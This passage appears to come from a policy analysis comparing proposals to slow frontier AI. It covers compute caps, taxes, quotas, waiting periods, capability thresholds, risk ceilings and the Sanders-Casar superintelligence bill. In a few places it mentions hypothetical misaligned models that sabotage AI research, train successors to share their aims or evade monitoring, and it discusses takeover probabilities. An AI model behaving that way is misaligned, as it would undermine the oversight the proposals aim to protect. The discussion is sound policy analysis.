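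### Chips that run models but cannot train them

A working paper from October 2026 proposed that, for about ten years, chips that can only run finished models replace those that can also train new ones. This restriction would spare the customers whom a data-centre moratorium harms, because existing models could keep answering questions and summarising records, and companies could build more capacity to run them.

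A restriction on chips could target training specifically because training a model uses chips differently from running one. To run a model, a chip passes data through it in one direction. To train one, the chips must also work backwards from each error to calculate how every parameter should change, which takes more memory, and thousands of chips have to exchange those corrections over very fast connections. A manufacturer could make a chip poor at training by limiting its memory or its connections to other chips.

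Training and inference use the same core arithmetic, though, so "inference-only" may describe a large difference in efficiency rather than an absolute barrier. Some training methods avoid the backward calculation. They make small random changes to a model, run each version, and move towards the changes that scored best. These methods currently waste a lot of computing power, but ten years would give people plenty of time and motivation to improve them.

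The proposal would restrict a very broad range of training but little inference. Unless governments allowed exceptions, it would stop a research group from training a small model to read X-rays, as well as a company from training the next frontier system. It would also miss some of the work that makes AI more capable. Developers could still give existing models better tools, let them reason for longer, or set thousands of copies to work on research. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference, so a company could collect those attempts during the pause and train on them afterward.

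The transition would also be slow. Governments would have to find the training chips already in use, withdraw them, and make sure nobody had hidden enough for a large run. Once factories had switched to the new chips, they would find it hard to switch back quickly, so a wavering government would struggle to abandon the restriction. It would be equally hard to shorten the restriction if researchers learned in the third year how to train advanced systems safely.

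### A flat tax on AI output

Taxes restrict an activity less directly, by making it more expensive. A token tax would charge for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) that a language model reads or writes. Customers could continue any use, but would drop those worth less to them than the tax.

Calero sees some advantages in taxes generally. They let the most valuable uses continue, whereas a cap may force a regulator to decide who gets the permitted amount. They also make the cost to industry more predictable and raise money that governments can spend on reducing the risk. He thinks taxes suit harms that grow gradually and caps suit harms that appear suddenly past some point, because nobody can be sure what tax would keep companies below that point.

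A flat token tax is nevertheless poorly aimed at catastrophic risk. Calero points out that this risk comes mainly from models becoming more capable, and much less from more people using them. The tax would apply both to a hospital summarizing records and to an agent probing a network for weaknesses. If it applied only to tokens that companies sell, it would also exempt the models they run for their own research. It might even make research relatively more attractive, since chips would earn less from serving customers.

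If the tax is a flat amount per token, it can give customers more reason to choose powerful models. Suppose a powerful model costs $20 per million tokens, a weak one costs 20 cents, and the tax is $1 per million. The powerful model's price rises by 5%, while the weak model becomes six times as expensive. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this effect, but it still wouldn't separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.

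A tax that reduces companies' revenue has the indirect benefit of slowing development somewhat, because they use revenue to attract investment and pay for research. Calero acknowledges this but considers it much less direct than a limit on training.

A token tax meant to limit unemployment would at least act on deployment, where the harm would occur, but it would fall equally on tools that help people do their jobs and on systems that replace them. Calero would prefer a tax that rises with a model's capability, assuming that more capable systems are more likely to replace workers, though he admits this may be wrong. He also notes that if any such tax became too high, businesses would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

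### Caps on training runs

A cap on training runs comes closer to the source of the danger. It prohibits anyone from using more than a stated amount of compute to train a single model. Finished models can stay in service, and data-centre construction can continue, as can the small runs behind most specialised AI systems. But the cap also blocks large runs that are harmless, such as one for a model that generates video.

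A restriction on final training runs alone would probably miss most of the compute a company uses for research and development. Calero reports an estimate that these runs, which produce the models a company releases, take only about 10% of that compute. He warns that this is a single estimate for one company in one year, with some further evidence from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies, and that the share could change. Most of the rest goes into experiments and generating training data, where companies find most of their better methods.

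A company with 100 units of research compute might use ten for its final training run. A cap that halves the run frees five units, which the company can move to its other research, raising that from 90 units to 95. Its next model will be smaller than planned, but its methods may improve slightly faster, and those methods will let it get more out of every later run. Limits on total research compute would address this problem more directly.

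The example somewhat understates what a cap can do, because some methods only work in large models. Calero doubts that researchers could have developed useful reasoning in a system as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however many experiments they ran. A cap would keep companies from discovering the methods that appear only at the next scale. Calero also expects a longer-lasting cap to slow progress, because a model's capabilities depend heavily on the total compute behind it. He objects to a six-month pause because chips and methods would keep improving during it, allowing a rapid recovery afterward.

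A training cap is easier to enforce than most alternatives because thousands of chips working together for months on a single job are hard to disguise. Calero therefore keeps one in his own plan as a safeguard against companies that evade other limits.

### Why compute thresholds became less accurate

A cap needs a numerical threshold, and so do many laws that place extra duties on the most powerful models without stopping training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses 10^26. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill that also uses 10^26 and is meant to cover only frontier models, not ordinary commercial AI.

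Those thresholds made most sense when developers improved models chiefly by making pretraining larger. A bigger pretraining run usually produced a more capable model, so an official could rank models fairly well by one number. Several changes then weakened the connection:

- Developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning after pretraining. A threshold that counts only the pretraining stage misses this work.
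- Models learned to reason at length before answering. The same model can now solve harder problems if its user pays for more computing at the time, and none of that appears in the training total.
- Through distillation, a small model can acquire some of a large one's abilities for much less compute.
- Training methods became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, a capability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years' time.

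These changes let capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper and more plentiful chips let a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. A threshold that isn't updated can therefore become both too lax and too strict. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which made it exceptional in 2023. A threshold of 10^25 would still cover GPT-4 today, although far more capable systems have since appeared.

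Lawmakers can fix some of this. California's law counts reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model as well as the original training run. Regular revision would help with efficiency gains, but the political arrangements may not allow it. Under the Senate bill that Biometric Update describes, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That protects companies from a regulator that keeps widening its own powers, but it also means a simple technical correction would need a vote in both chambers.

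Training compute is still a useful first filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely, even though it cannot identify which ones are dangerous. That limitation becomes a problem when exceeding a compute threshold is itself the offence.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders introduced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 23 September 2026. It combines a compute threshold with a ban based on capabilities. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, temporarily pause work on advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

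According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. For the temporary pause, the bill's summary defines advanced AI as any system trained with 10^25 operations or more.

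Sanders and Casar had already narrowed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from earlier that month, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have argued that GPT-6 Astra was already illegal, since OpenAI's president had claimed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. People could still disagree about which humans to compare it with and how to count domains.

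Both parts of the definition describe the real danger, so in principle they would cover little that was harmless, but they are hard to apply in time. A company may not know whether a system exceeds human performance until it has built and tested it, and nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. A ban on developing such systems therefore depends on predicting what they will be able to do. Officials can check before training starts whether it would exceed 10^25 operations, but a pause at that threshold would also cover many models that are far from superintelligent.

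Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. Work on small medical models could continue, but a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would have to wait, however safe it was. Some dangerous work might also continue. A thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each would use 10^27 in total, but none would produce an advanced system, so the bill might not stop them unless officials treated them as preparation for one.

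The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, and the bill would ban systems that display them. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new department to watch for. A literal ban could reach most chatbots, because a model that can write a convincing lie for a novel already has some capacity to deceive. Treating that capacity as a warning sign would lead only to closer inspection.

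Self-modification is also hard to define. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. In the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But an AI system that writes the training code for its successor is helping to make a different system, not changing its own functions. Whether the ban covered this activity, which worries many supporters of a slowdown most, would depend on how officials interpreted self-modification.

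Vague terms are riskier when the penalties are harsh. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that people who recklessly violated the proposed law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. A cautious company would avoid work that a prosecutor might later call superintelligence, even if most experts thought it safe, so the ban could in practice prevent a good deal more work than its text prohibits.

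The pause would begin immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Staffing depends on budgets and appointments, so a president or a Congress that neglected either could prolong the pause for years, regardless of the risk. After the pause, the bill becomes more precise. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, would submit plans before development, and would need the department's approval before releasing each system to the public. The department could also order a company to modify a particular system or disconnect it from the internet. In Kaplow's terms, the bill starts with a rule that officials can apply at once and moves to a standard when they have the staff to judge individual cases.

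The bill had little chance of passing from the start. The Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted, and the bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it in the autumn.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Every threshold so far applies to a chip, a building or a model. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would choose which companies to regulate based on traits of the company itself, such as how much it spends on AI research.

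A company is a more stable target than a model. Developers change their models constantly and may combine several in one product, so officials can struggle to tell where one model ends and another begins. A company's annual research spending is easier to track, and it stays meaningful when training methods become more efficient. A spending test also spares a university or start-up that adapts a powerful model.

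Rules for a whole company can address dangers that arise before there is a finished model to regulate. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, such rules for OpenAI could have covered its testing environments, security and internal use of AI.

There is a serious argument for keeping restrictions focused on models. LawAI, a legal research group, told a California working group that the special problems of advanced AI come from the characteristics of the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. A rule that covered only large companies would miss a stolen frontier model run by a small company, which might have a tiny research budget but would still pose the danger. It would also miss a capable open-weight model run by such a company.

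Calero warns that if each company's research compute were limited, a developer might split into several legal entities to stay under the limit. A regulator would need to add together the compute of related firms. He also points out that such limits would hold back only the leaders while other companies caught up. The leaders would then have more rivals close to the frontier, which could make some risks worse.

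Lawmakers have started to combine the two approaches. California's law sets a compute threshold for frontier models and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a federal draft that likewise separately defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Requiring a company to meet both tests exempts small developers and large firms that do no frontier work, but it also exempts a small developer with an unusually dangerous model.

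A regulator that has chosen which company to restrict must also decide what the company should stop doing. Google trains frontier models, but it also runs a search engine, maps and email for billions of people. An order to halt all of Google's computing would target a single company but shut down these services along with the AI training. To restrict only the dangerous work, a regulator would have to know what the company's chips were doing.

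## Narrow limits on the work that makes AI more capable

A regulator who wanted to slow Google's AI research without affecting its search engine would have to separate the two within one company. Some proposals made in 2026 do this by dividing a company's compute into one share for customers and another for research. Others depend on which models a company uses in its research, or on how capable or dangerous its next model is likely to be.

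### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for training, experiments and the AI systems that help the company's own researchers. A company that had been using half its compute for this work would have to cut that share by 90%. Its customers would notice little at first and might even get better service, since the company would have to find outside work for its chips or leave them idle.

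Companies could try to pass research off as customer service. An AI company might sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, the group wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customers' data or other records from serving them. The second condition would also affect some harmless work, because a company could no longer train on the conversations in which its product failed.

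Another difficulty with the quota for safety research is that a lot of AI research serves both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and the company knows far more than any regulator about why it is doing the work. The group would therefore require companies to publish research done under the quota. A company that used its safety quota to improve its models would pay for all the computing and give the results to its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for.

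Full publication would prevent some of the research, because safety researchers need to study the newest systems and a company will not let them use its production code if the code then becomes public. The group would therefore let companies withhold approved details, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would start the quota at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability work, and raise it towards 25% if the research proved useful. Publication discourages capability work but gives companies no reason to do good safety work, so a company could fill the quota with large, uninformative experiments.

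The group estimated the combined effect with its forecasting model, using the central assumptions of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It assumed that the quotas begin when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, and that the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Under these assumptions, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability.

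For example, suppose an early stage of automated research takes twelve months at full speed and a later one takes one month, and the quotas make both take three times as long. The quotas then add 24 months to the early stage but only two to the later, more dangerous one. The group considers this a serious defect of fixed compute shares. Its projections also come from the people who designed the proposal, and they depend on uncertain guesses about how much AI will speed up research.

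Percentage quotas also become weaker limits as companies grow, because they allow more research. If a company's total compute increases tenfold, 5% of the new total is half of its old total. The group proposes that officials measure the capabilities of new models and tighten the quotas if progress is too fast. A requirement to serve customers could also make AI cheaper and spread it faster through workplaces. That would help people who want the benefits of existing models but worry those who fear unemployment.

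### A cap and a tax on research compute

Calero would cap the number of operations each company could use for research each year, whatever share of the company's total compute that represents. The cap would cover any computing the company controls or buys if the output benefits its research and development, and failed runs would count. Calero admits that some cases are hard to classify, such as a company's internal use of AI for its finances.

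Below the cap, a company would pay a tax that rises with its compute use. The tax would start only above a certain size, so a university or small developer would pay nothing. Calero adds a separate cap on single training runs, because a company could otherwise use most of its yearly allowance on one enormous run. With an allowance of 100 units, for example, it might put 80 into a single model and give up most of its experiments. The cap on single runs also acts faster, since a limit on experiments takes time to affect the models a company can build.

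A company could earn a larger allowance by presenting a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that it can manage faster progress safely. Safety research would then be worth money to the company even if customers did not care about it. But somebody would have to judge the safety case, which requires much more expertise than counting operations.

The plan leaves customers' use of existing models alone, but it would still restrict harmless research. A frontier company that wanted to use a lot of compute on a model for designing materials would have to take it from the same allowance as its language models. The cap could also miss much of the field's progress, because methods spread between companies through published papers and other routes. Calero suggests that stopping this might require a limit on the whole field as well as on single companies. Such a limit would reach universities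 and small firms, so the plan would lose much of its precision.

Calero's reasoning for choosing both a cap and a tax resembles an argument that the economist Martin Weitzman made in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew exactly what companies would lose by cutting back could get the same result with either instrument. But regulators have to guess. If they guess wrong, a cap still controls the amount but may cost companies far more than expected, while a tax sets the price of each unit but may leave companies doing far more or less than the regulator wanted. Weitzman advises choosing the instrument that would do less damage if the guess is wrong.

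Suppose a regulator wants a company to use 100 units of research compute and expects a tax of $10 million per unit to achieve this. If the company values compute more than the regulator thought, it might pay the tax and use 120 units. If it values compute less, it might use only 80. A cap would hold it to 100 in both cases.

Whether the tax or the cap is better depends on the harm. If every unit does $10 million of harm, the tax is better. An eager company would use 20 more units under the tax than under the cap. If these are worth an average of $11 million each to it, the gain after subtracting the harm is $20 million. A less eager company would give up 20 units that are worth less to it than the harm they do.

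But suppose the first 110 units are harmless and using any more causes a disaster costing $5 billion. An eager company would pay the tax, use 120 units and cause the disaster. The cap would prevent it, though it would also block ten harmless units. In general, Weitzman found that a cap does better when the harm from each additional unit rises more steeply than the cost of giving each one up, and a tax does better when the harm rises less steeply.

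This supports Calero's view that a cap suits catastrophic risks and a tax suits harms that grow gradually. The example favors caps, though, because the regulator knows that the danger starts at 110 units. A cap set at 115 would also fail. A regulator who did not know the danger point would have to set the cap well below the best estimate, which would stop more harmless research.

Calero also notes that companies will pay more for research compute as their methods improve, so a fixed tax gradually loses its effect. He sees some advantage in this, since it releases pressure that would build up under a fixed cap. It is less attractive if the most profitable research is also the most dangerous, because a company that expects AI to automate its research might willingly pay a tax that deters everyone else. Letting companies trade permits, as some governments do for carbon emissions, has a similar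 problem. A computing operation used for frontier research carries more risk than one used in a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a company emits it.

These limits on research would do little to slow job losses from existing models. To address those losses, Calero proposes his separate tax on the use of more capable systems, but only after looking for evidence of how the losses occur. If they depended mainly on how much businesses used AI, a flat rate would be better, and if AI was not replacing workers at all, there should be no tax. Officials would also need a way to rank systems by capability, and Calero thinks the obvious measure, computing per request, is a poor one.

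### Keeping new models out of AI research

A company with plenty of compute may still progress slowly if it can only use older AI systems in its research. As an alternative to its compute quotas, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to carry out or assist with AI research. Companies could still train new models and sell them to the public during those nine months.

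Amodei proposed a shorter waiting period on 30 November 2026, as one of five principles for a law on frontier companies. According to Diario TI, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, but he does not object to AI assisting human researchers.

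Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei had asked the government to require tests for several dangers, including automated AI research. A waiting period would apply even if the tests found nothing wrong. It would give human researchers time to study a new model's behaviour before the model began shaping the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).

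A fixed wait has more effect when AI is improving faster. In the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, three generations of models took six, three and one and a half months, because companies immediately used each new model to develop the next. A 90-day wait before each generation would lengthen the first interval by half and roughly triple the last, so the three generations would take about 19 months instead of ten and a half. With a nine-month wait, they would take a little over three years. These figures assume that research stops during each wait. The real delay would be smaller, because a company would continue its research with older models.

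The AI Futures Project's own model shows a similar pattern. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute quotas at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. It also has a larger effect if AI research accelerates sharply. The group hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid, since they should expect it to have little effect.

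The rule has two other advantages, according to the AI Futures Project. A misaligned model might sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims, and the wait would mean that models capable of this got the chance later. The public would also probably use new models before the company's own researchers did. At present a company can work with a powerful model for months before outsiders know what it can do.

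Anthropic has voluntarily started a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the period, and that he thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

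In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, which is substantial but still short if alignment needs many years of work.

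Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI calls even the longer waits "too fast" and says Amodei's proposals would do nothing to prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams (2026). Yoon is right that companies could still speed up well beyond today's pace. In the example above, three generations arrive in 19 months even with the 90-day wait, whereas one generation took a year before the acceleration. A waiting period sets a minimum interval between generations, but it does not limit how much more capable each generation can be.

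Some evidence suggests that the waits would already affect real work. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That is far from runaway improvement, but a company would lose some of that speed if it had to set its best model aside for three months.

Companies might be able to avoid much of the wait. Amodei's version applies only to a much more capable model, so a developer could train a series of slightly better ones. The nine-month rule prevents this by covering every new model, but both versions depend on when training finishes. A company could declare an early version complete and keep improving it during the wait. It could also use the new model's answers to train an older one, or give the older model better tools. A regulator would have to say how much an old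 model could change before it counted as new.

AI research is also hard to define. A programmer who asks a new model to repair the company's website is not doing it, but one who asks the model to speed up a data-processing program might be. The AI Futures Project believes that auditors could learn to classify such activity. The group would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would give them up if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Without these exceptions, a company could not use its best model to look for flaws in that model, and would waste some of the time the rule had gained.

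### Stopping at a level of capability

Under Amodei's fifth principle, a qualified agency would set a series of capability thresholds and could block a company from training or deploying a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute, but that he has not proposed values for the thresholds.

In principle such a rule is more precise than a compute cap, because it could spare a large harmless run and stop a small dangerous one. It would need much better information, though, and Amodei's three remaining principles are meant to supply it:

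- Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
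- The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would become compulsory at every frontier company, on the pattern of banking supervision.

Mowshowitz doubts that the risk assessments and tests would have much force. He does not see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not get around. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and treats a separate one as its real policy. Companies already test their models before release, and he thinks more testing will matter only if a bad result has consequences.

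It is also uncertain whether Anthropic would support a law like this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but wrote in a post reprinted by Common Dreams that the company should be judged by its actions. He says Anthropic has backed just one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, so the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

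OpenAI's proposal, which Altman and Brockman published the same day, also has thresholds, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. At the first, it would have to show that people can still follow what the model is doing (monitorability), because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

Altman and Brockman add a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people AI should become. They argue that a system vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if perfectly aligned. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit. The article does not say how high the first limit should be or who should decide when to raise it, so the limit could be anything from a near-pause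 to no restriction.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of AI progress in an essay on 22 November. OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often express the same quantity on a logarithmic scale and call it loss.

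Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore apply a limit before an expensive run began. Unlike a compute threshold, loss also stays meaningful when training becomes more efficient, because equally good models have about the same loss however much compute a company used to train them.

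However, loss describes a model only after pretraining, and reinforcement learning can then change the model a great deal. A company could take two copies of the same pretrained model, train one to write polite emails and the other to break into computer networks, and report the same loss for both. A limit on loss alone would also permit any amount of reinforcement learning on a model just within the limit. Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks of loss, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

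Perplexity is also an awkward basis for a limit defined relative to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans did, though those models were plainly not more intelligent than humans. Officials could use perplexity to compare models tested on the same text, but they would need another measure to decide how far a model exceeded human ability.

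### A ceiling on risk

In theory, the most precise rule would limit risk directly. Under the AI Futures Project's fourth option, outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, and the company would have to keep that average below a ceiling. The group's example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk a month.

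Such a ceiling would reward any measure that made a company safer. A developer could choose a design that needed ten times as much computing but was easier to monitor, because the lower risk would let it continue. A developer that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have a reason to withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a compute cap would only slow the developer down. A company with a strong safety case could advance quickly. None of the other proposals distinguishes so well between safe and dangerous fast work.

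A ceiling of 1% a month is still very high. The group compares it with aviation, where US regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. A company's 1% monthly risk, if spread evenly, would be about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the possible outcome is far worse than a plane crash.

The ceiling also does little to cap total risk unless it comes with a time limit. Suppose three companies each run a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month, and the risks are independent. The chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. Over 17 months, that chance falls to 0.99^51, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%. After 30 months, the total risk is about 60%.

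The AI Futures Project chose its 1% figure to match the 40% risk in its example of careful regulation. The example assumes that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at virtually all intellectual work. But the ceiling is meant to make companies more careful, which usually takes longer. If caution added a year, the total risk over those 30 months could reach 60%. After about 46 months at the ceiling, it would be 75%, the same as with no regulation.

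Companies might use the extra months to make their systems much safer, and the monthly risk could fall close to zero once they had solved the main problems, but the ceiling does not require this. A regulator could instead limit the total risk over the whole transition and calculate the monthly risk that limit allows. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each of the three companies would have to average less than about 0.57% a month.

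The total risk also depends on the number of companies. Five companies, each at 1% a month, would reach a combined 40% in about ten months, and a developer that split in two might claim two allowances. A limit shared by the whole industry would avoid both problems, but the government would have to divide the permitted risk among competitors.

The calculations are useful only if assessors can estimate these probabilities, and there is good reason to doubt that they can. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued in November that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. Common Dreams reports that they warned that approving models case by case could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. They were criticising Amodei's plan, but the objection applies at least as strongly to their own organisation's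 fourth option. If one assessor puts the risk at 0.2% and another at 5%, averaging the two estimates does not settle who is right.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. It says the ceiling would require competent assessors who could withstand pressure from companies, and that a poorly run version could replace rules that are harder to manipulate. Monthly estimates might also miss slower dangers, such as a competitor stealing a model and developing it further, and give companies little reason to fund long-term safety research. The group still considers the ceiling the best system in principle, but puts it last because it needs the most preparation.

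### Comparing the proposals

The following table compares the main proposals. Where it gives no figure for a proposal's strength, its supporters have not chosen one.

| Proposal | Target | Strength | Preparation needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for customers (AI Futures Project) | Compute left over for development | Severe at 70%; a pause at 100% | Very little at 100%; auditors who can check compute use at 70% | Research can still grow as the company's total compute grows |
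| Minimum share for published safety research (AI Futures Project) | How companies use research compute | About 5% at first, rising to 25% | Rules on what companies may keep secret | The research may be useless |
| Nine-month rule (AI Futures Project) | New models in AI research | Greatest when AI is improving quickly | A working definition of AI research | Companies can improve their older models |
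| Risk ceiling (AI Futures Project) | Estimated chance of catastrophe | 1% per company per month in the group's example | Expert assessors and an agreed method | Estimates are unreliable, and total risk grows with time |
| Cap on research compute (Calero) | Each company's yearly research | A fixed limit that officials can adjust | Common accounting rules | Companies may label research as customer service |
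| Rising tax on research compute (Calero) | Research below the cap | Depends on the rate | The same accounting, and a way to set the rate | The most dangerous research may be profitable enough to continue |
| Cap on single training runs (Calero) | Very large runs | A fixed limit | Little | Misses most experiments |
| Tax on using capable systems (Calero) | Job losses | Depends on the rate | Data on jobs and a measure of capability | Businesses can switch to open-weight models |
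| Waiting period (Amodei) | Much more capable models in AI research | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Definitions of a new model and of AI research | Leaves room for rapid acceleration |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Models whose safety lags behind their capability | A halt until safety improves | Reliable tests and an expert agency | Officials may discover the danger too late |
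| Evolving limit (OpenAI) | AI far more capable than people | Unspecified | Shared measures and a body to set the limit | No agreed way to compare AI with people |

A government could combine these limits. The AI Futures Project recommends picking either its compute quotas or its nine-month rule, but Calero designs his limits to work together, and a waiting period could be added to them. A cap on research compute would slow a company that makes steady progress by running enormous numbers of experiments, while a waiting period would do little to stop it. If AI systems became good enough at research to need far fewer experiments, the cap would restrain the company less and the waiting period would restrain it more. Using both would cover either case, but the regulator would need a reliable account of the company's computing and a way to recognise AI research.

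## When a restriction should start, tighten and end

Bad timing can make a restriction both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, however carefully it defines the activity and the companies it covers. For example, a cap on research compute that began three years before any model was dangerous would restrict three years of harmless work. If it then expired a month before the dangerous models arrived, it would also miss the only work it was meant to stop.

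### The critical window

Preparation for a danger often does the most good just before the danger arrives. Calero calls the range of AI capabilities just before that point the critical window. Models in this window are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, but cannot yet do the worst damage. Researchers who worry about misalignment could use them to reproduce the failures they fear on a small scale and to help with safety research. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten called a pause timed with this window in mind a "Surgical Pause".

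Different risks have different windows. Calero suggests that the window for unemployment might open when AI first begins to displace workers, because people could then see what was coming and politicians would have the most support for measures such as unemployment compensation. The window for misalignment could open years earlier or later, so a single starting date would be wrong for some risks.

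Nobody knows where the windows begin, and researchers may not recognise one even while in it. Extra time inside a window can also do harm. The longer a nearly dangerous model exists, the more chances thieves have to steal it and the more developers learn to build something similar. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the delay could leave the world worse off. Even useful preparation eventually has diminishing returns, and researchers then need slightly stronger models to learn anything new. Calero therefore prefers that officials tighten and loosen limits rather than impose a halt at one level.

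### Why a short pause can gain nothing

Suppose, for illustration, that an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year and that the critical window for some danger is 10 points wide. Without a restriction, AI crosses the window in eight months. A six-month pause before the window delays its opening by six months, but AI still crosses it in eight. Researchers gain those six months with models too weak to teach them much about the danger. This is Calero's main objection to short, early pauses.

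The result can be worse still, because chips and methods keep improving during a pause. This unused progress is called an overhang. Once the pause ends, the same money buys a larger training run, and better methods produce a more capable model from a run of any given size. Investors may also spend more because they expect a better return. If the index then rises by 20 points a year for a while, AI could cross the window in six months.

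| Restriction | Months spent in the critical window |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Six-month pause before the window | 8 |
| The same pause, then a rebound to 20 points a year | 6 |
| Six-month pause halfway through the window | 14, or 13 with the same rebound |
| Half speed throughout the window | 16 |

The rebound matters less if the window is far away. In the example, AI falls 7.5 points behind its original path during the pause and makes up five points a year afterwards. It would return to that path after 18 months, when the index had risen by 30 points. A window beyond that point would open on the same date as it would have without a pause, and would again last eight months. Calero expects the recovery to be incomplete, so some of the delay would remain.

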